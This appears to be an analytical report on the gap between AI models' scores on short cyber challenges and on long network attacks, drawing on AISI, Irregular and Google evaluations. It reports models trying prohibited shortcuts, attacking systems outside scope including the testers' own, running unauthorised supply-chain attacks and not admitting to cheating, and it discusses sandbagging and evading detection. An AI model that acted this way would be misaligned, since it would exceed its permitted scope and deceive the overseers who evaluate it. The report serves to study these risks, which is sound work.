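Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, is the best evidence that search became less of an obstacle during 2026, because it had no planted route and Astra still solved it in every completed run. Constantin reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". However, a router error exposed some internal services, which made the search easier. FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on real products, also has no planted route, and Astra failed 140 of its 226 challenges. Some of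 the failed challenges may have no solution that anyone could find, so the failures don't show how much of the search problem remains.

### Recovering from wrong turns

Until late 2025, giving a model more time rarely changed its result. AISI and Irregular attribute this to models' trouble keeping track of the situation, recovering from failures and planning far ahead. A model with these problems can still do well on short tasks, where there is less to keep track of and a mistake sets it back only a little.

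Differences between repeated attempts show how much a wrong turn can matter. In three attempts at the AgentCyberRange web applications, GPT-5.5 found 31 different flaws, but it found 14 of them in only one attempt, even though it was evidently able to find them. A tester can easily fix this on a short task by running the model again, but on a long attack the new attempt has to repeat everything that went right the first time.

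Models seem to have become much better at recovering from errors since then. On Zero Energy, the Astra models tested their own hypotheses and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. But Astra still failed about 40% of its attempts at CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long operations in which steps can go wrong.

### Staying undetected

AISI's early ranges had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so detection can't explain why models failed them. But detection could make a real network much harder to attack than any of these tests.

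The limited evidence on evading detection mostly suggests that models are weak at it. In March 2026 the NCSC considered attacks by the models of the time noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That assessment predates Astra, but Irregular found that Astra was no better at evasion than its predecessor, though it had improved at almost everything else.

Retrying makes detection more likely, so a method that works well in an unmonitored range could fail in a monitored one. AgentCyberRange lets agents take up to 500 steps inside a network. If each action independently had a 1% chance of making defenders respond, an intruder would get through 100 actions unnoticed 37% of the time, and through 500 actions less than 1% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real actions differ greatly in how suspicious they look.

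Testers have known about this gap since at least early 2025, when Ghanem said that the ability to avoid a monitoring system was probably the first thing to check when evaluating these risks. In 2026, Irregular listed evasion as a possible addition to FrontierCyber, which could require the model to reach its goal without triggering particular alerts. Tests may have been slow to include defenders partly because defenders make a test harder to repeat. A human team learns from each attack, and an automated one may have weaknesses that real defenders don't.

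### Scores that were too low

Some failures on long tasks came from limits that the testers set, most importantly the token budget. AISI found that the fewest tokens any model had used to solve a task rose with the time a human expert would need for it. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on one that would take an hour and billions on one that would take a week. A fixed budget is therefore most likely to run out on the longest tasks.

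The token budget had a large effect on results in a test as long as The Last Ones. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported no completions for Mythos Preview and concluded that it was no closer to a full attack than much weaker models.

The token budget also changes estimates of time horizons. For the strongest models AISI tested, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. With the larger budget, AISI's estimate of the rate of progress over the past year was about 60% higher.

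More tokens can't make up for every weakness, though. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. At that rate, the model would need about 31 billion tokens per attempt to reach 80%.

Raising the token budget also eventually stops being worth the cost. AISI and Irregular found that as the budget grows, the cost per success first falls, because more attempts succeed, and then rises. By then, most of the extra spending goes to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or is following a useless lead.

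AISI thinks more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. A model can run an exploit and see whether it worked, but it usually can't check whether a defender has noticed. More compute may therefore help much less with evasion than with exploitation. That would fit Irregular's results, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Weak scaffolds can also produce low scores, as GPT-5's very different results on the university network showed. But PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold built for penetration testing, failed the same AgentCyberRange tasks as the general agents, so better software around the model doesn't necessarily solve the problem of deciding what to do next.

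Refusals could widen the gap if models refused long attacks more often than puzzles, which is plausible because an attack on a company network looks more like a crime. However, refusals can't explain Claude Opus 4.7's low score inside AgentCyberRange's networks, because Liu and colleagues excluded refused runs from that score. They also probably don't explain failures in AISI's main tests, because AISI usually switches the safeguards off.

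### Could models be failing on purpose?

A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. It would have a reason to do so if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions or retraining. Sandbagging would make the test results understate the danger, however much time and effort the testers allowed. In December 2025, AISI ran an exercise to evaluate ten methods of detecting it.

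A model has to recognise when it is being tested if it is to underperform only in tests. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform and had taken measures to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. This shows that an agent can learn a lot about who is testing it, but not that it would use the information to do worse.

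A model that believes its targets are simulated may take risks that it would otherwise avoid. This could raise its score and make its behaviour look more dangerous than it would be in normal use. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while maintaining that they were simulated.

None of the published cyber results require sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, to explain them. A model underperforming to appear harmless would also have done badly on Google's short challenges, since those triggered the alert, but Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard ones. This makes sandbagging an unlikely cause of the gap but doesn't rule it out, because a model could in principle hide only its most advanced skills. The later successes of other models don't show whether Gemini 3 Pro was holding anything back.

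### Prohibited shortcuts

Other errors make scores too high, particularly on short tasks. In July 2026, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models examined had tried prohibited shortcuts in AISI's cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal in a way the task should not permit. The term doesn't imply intent to deceive.

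The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Common methods of cheating included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the test software for the answer. AISI found these attempts with an AI monitor that read the full record of each run. AISI checked the monitor against examples that people had identified, but it may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher.

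More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI concludes that how developers train a model substantially affects how often it cheats. The two Anthropic models cheated least often. However, in September AISI found on a related test that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

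In one case, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task so that no model could solve it. The model under test kept trying to solve it, to the point of attempting to get into AISI's own test systems from an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. OpenAI found a similar connection between impossible tasks and rule-breaking after its models attacked Hugging Face.

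Testers can't reliably detect cheating by asking a model about it or reading its reasoning. When asked, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning contained no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87%. Testers therefore have to examine what the model did, which takes time. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of Sol.

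Shortcuts probably explain little of the gap between short and long tests, at least in AISI's results. People at AISI review the records behind every capability result it publishes, and AISI knows of no successful cheating in those results. Even if every cheating attempt the monitor detected had succeeded and counted, those attempts would have added at most 8 to 14 percentage points to a model's overall score. Undetected attempts could add more, but the gap in Google's results was much larger, from 92% to zero.

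If a short task is supposed to measure whether a model can exploit one particular flaw, reaching the flag another way spoils the measurement. Zero Energy had no planted solution, and the aim was to find a route the designers hadn't thought of while staying within the simulated network.

### Recall and generous scoring

On short tasks built from old puzzles or documented vulnerabilities, models can also use memorised information. This may partly explain why Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench but 39% on newer flaws. Memorised information helps less in an attack on a newly built network, though a model can still recognise familiar software in it. But memorisation alone can't explain Google's results, because Google's short challenges were private.

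Google's scoring rule, which counted a task as solved if the model succeeded once in 75 attempts, may have mattered much more. A model can solve nearly every short task under this rule while being quite unreliable at each one, and in a long attack the chance of failure grows with every step.

The table below is for a hypothetical model with the same success rate at every skill. The model has 75 independent attempts at each challenge, and a complete attack requires four skills in a row.

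| Success rate at one skill | Short task solved in 75 attempts | Complete attack solved in 75 attempts | Expected number of attacks solved, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 0.05% | 0.01 |
| 10% | Over 99% | 0.7% | 0.1 |
| 20% | Over 99% | 11% | 1.5 |
| 50% | Over 99% | 99% | 12.9 |

A model with a 10% success rate would solve almost all the short tasks and probably none of the attacks, which is very close to Gemini 3 Pro's results. At 20%, it would still have about a one-in-five chance of solving none of the 13 attacks. At 50%, it would solve nearly all of them. Low reliability at each skill could therefore explain the gap between Google's two scores on its own, because it would lower the score on the attacks while the scoring rule for the short tasks would hide it.

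Google has not published the success rate per attempt, so nobody outside the company can check this explanation. The calculation also leaves out retries within an attempt and assumes that each stage of an attack is as hard as a short task. Evidence from other tests suggests that low reliability was not the only problem. In PACEbench and AgentCyberRange, agents captured a machine and then failed to use the information they found on it, a skill that short tasks would not have tested. Google could help show how much each problem contributed by publishing the success rates for the short tasks and the number of stages completed in the long ones.

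### Which causes weakened during 2026

The table ranks the causes by how much they probably contributed to the gap in late 2025. The order is a judgement, since no experiment has varied all the causes on the same model.

| Cause | Contribution in late 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing leads and using what earlier steps revealed | Large | Much weaker for the best models |
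| Accumulated failure with poor recovery | Large | Weaker, but still visible in long scenarios |
| At-least-once scoring of short tasks | Possibly large at Google | Remains wherever testers use the rule |
| Small token budgets | Moderate, and larger for newer models | Weaker where testers allow much longer runs |
| Recall of public solutions | Moderate on public tests | Remains on public tests |
| Weak scaffolds and refusals | Varied between tests | Remains, though some testers remove refusals |
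| Prohibited shortcuts | Small where people review the runs | Remains, and takes effort to detect |
| Deliberate underperformance | No good evidence of any | Not ruled out |

Poor choice of leads has the strongest evidence, because success rates changed substantially when researchers changed the hints but kept the same targets. Analyses of failed runs found the same weakness. The evidence for poor recovery is almost as strong, but it relies more on comparing different generations of models, which also differ in other ways. Scoring might deserve to rank higher, depending on success rates that Google has not published.

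Both main weaknesses shrank during 2026, and larger budgets made the improvement easier to see. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while both Astra models solved it in every run they completed. A change in scoring can't explain that difference, because Sol would have scored zero under any rule that requires a full solution. However, AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time or tokens, so the scores may overstate the difference in ability.

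These improvements don't address some of the differences between the tests and defended networks. A complete attack has to start from outside the network, which Zero Energy did not properly test because of the router error. Astra also solved none of FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, so it may still be unable to compromise products with the strongest protection. The biggest uncertainty is how well Astra would do against defenders who respond to the attack, because evasion hardly improved between Sol and Astra, and no defenders tried to stop Astra on Zero Energy.

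Defenders could also bring back the problem of failures compounding over many steps, which the best models have largely overcome. The imaginary model with a 70% success rate per try completed all 32 steps 42% of the time because it could try each step three times. If defenders noticed every failed try and closed the route, its chance of finishing would fall to about 1 in 90,000. Real defenders miss a lot, and Hugging Face's attackers had a whole weekend inside its systems. The true effect therefore lies somewhere between these extremes, but no published test of Astra has measured it.
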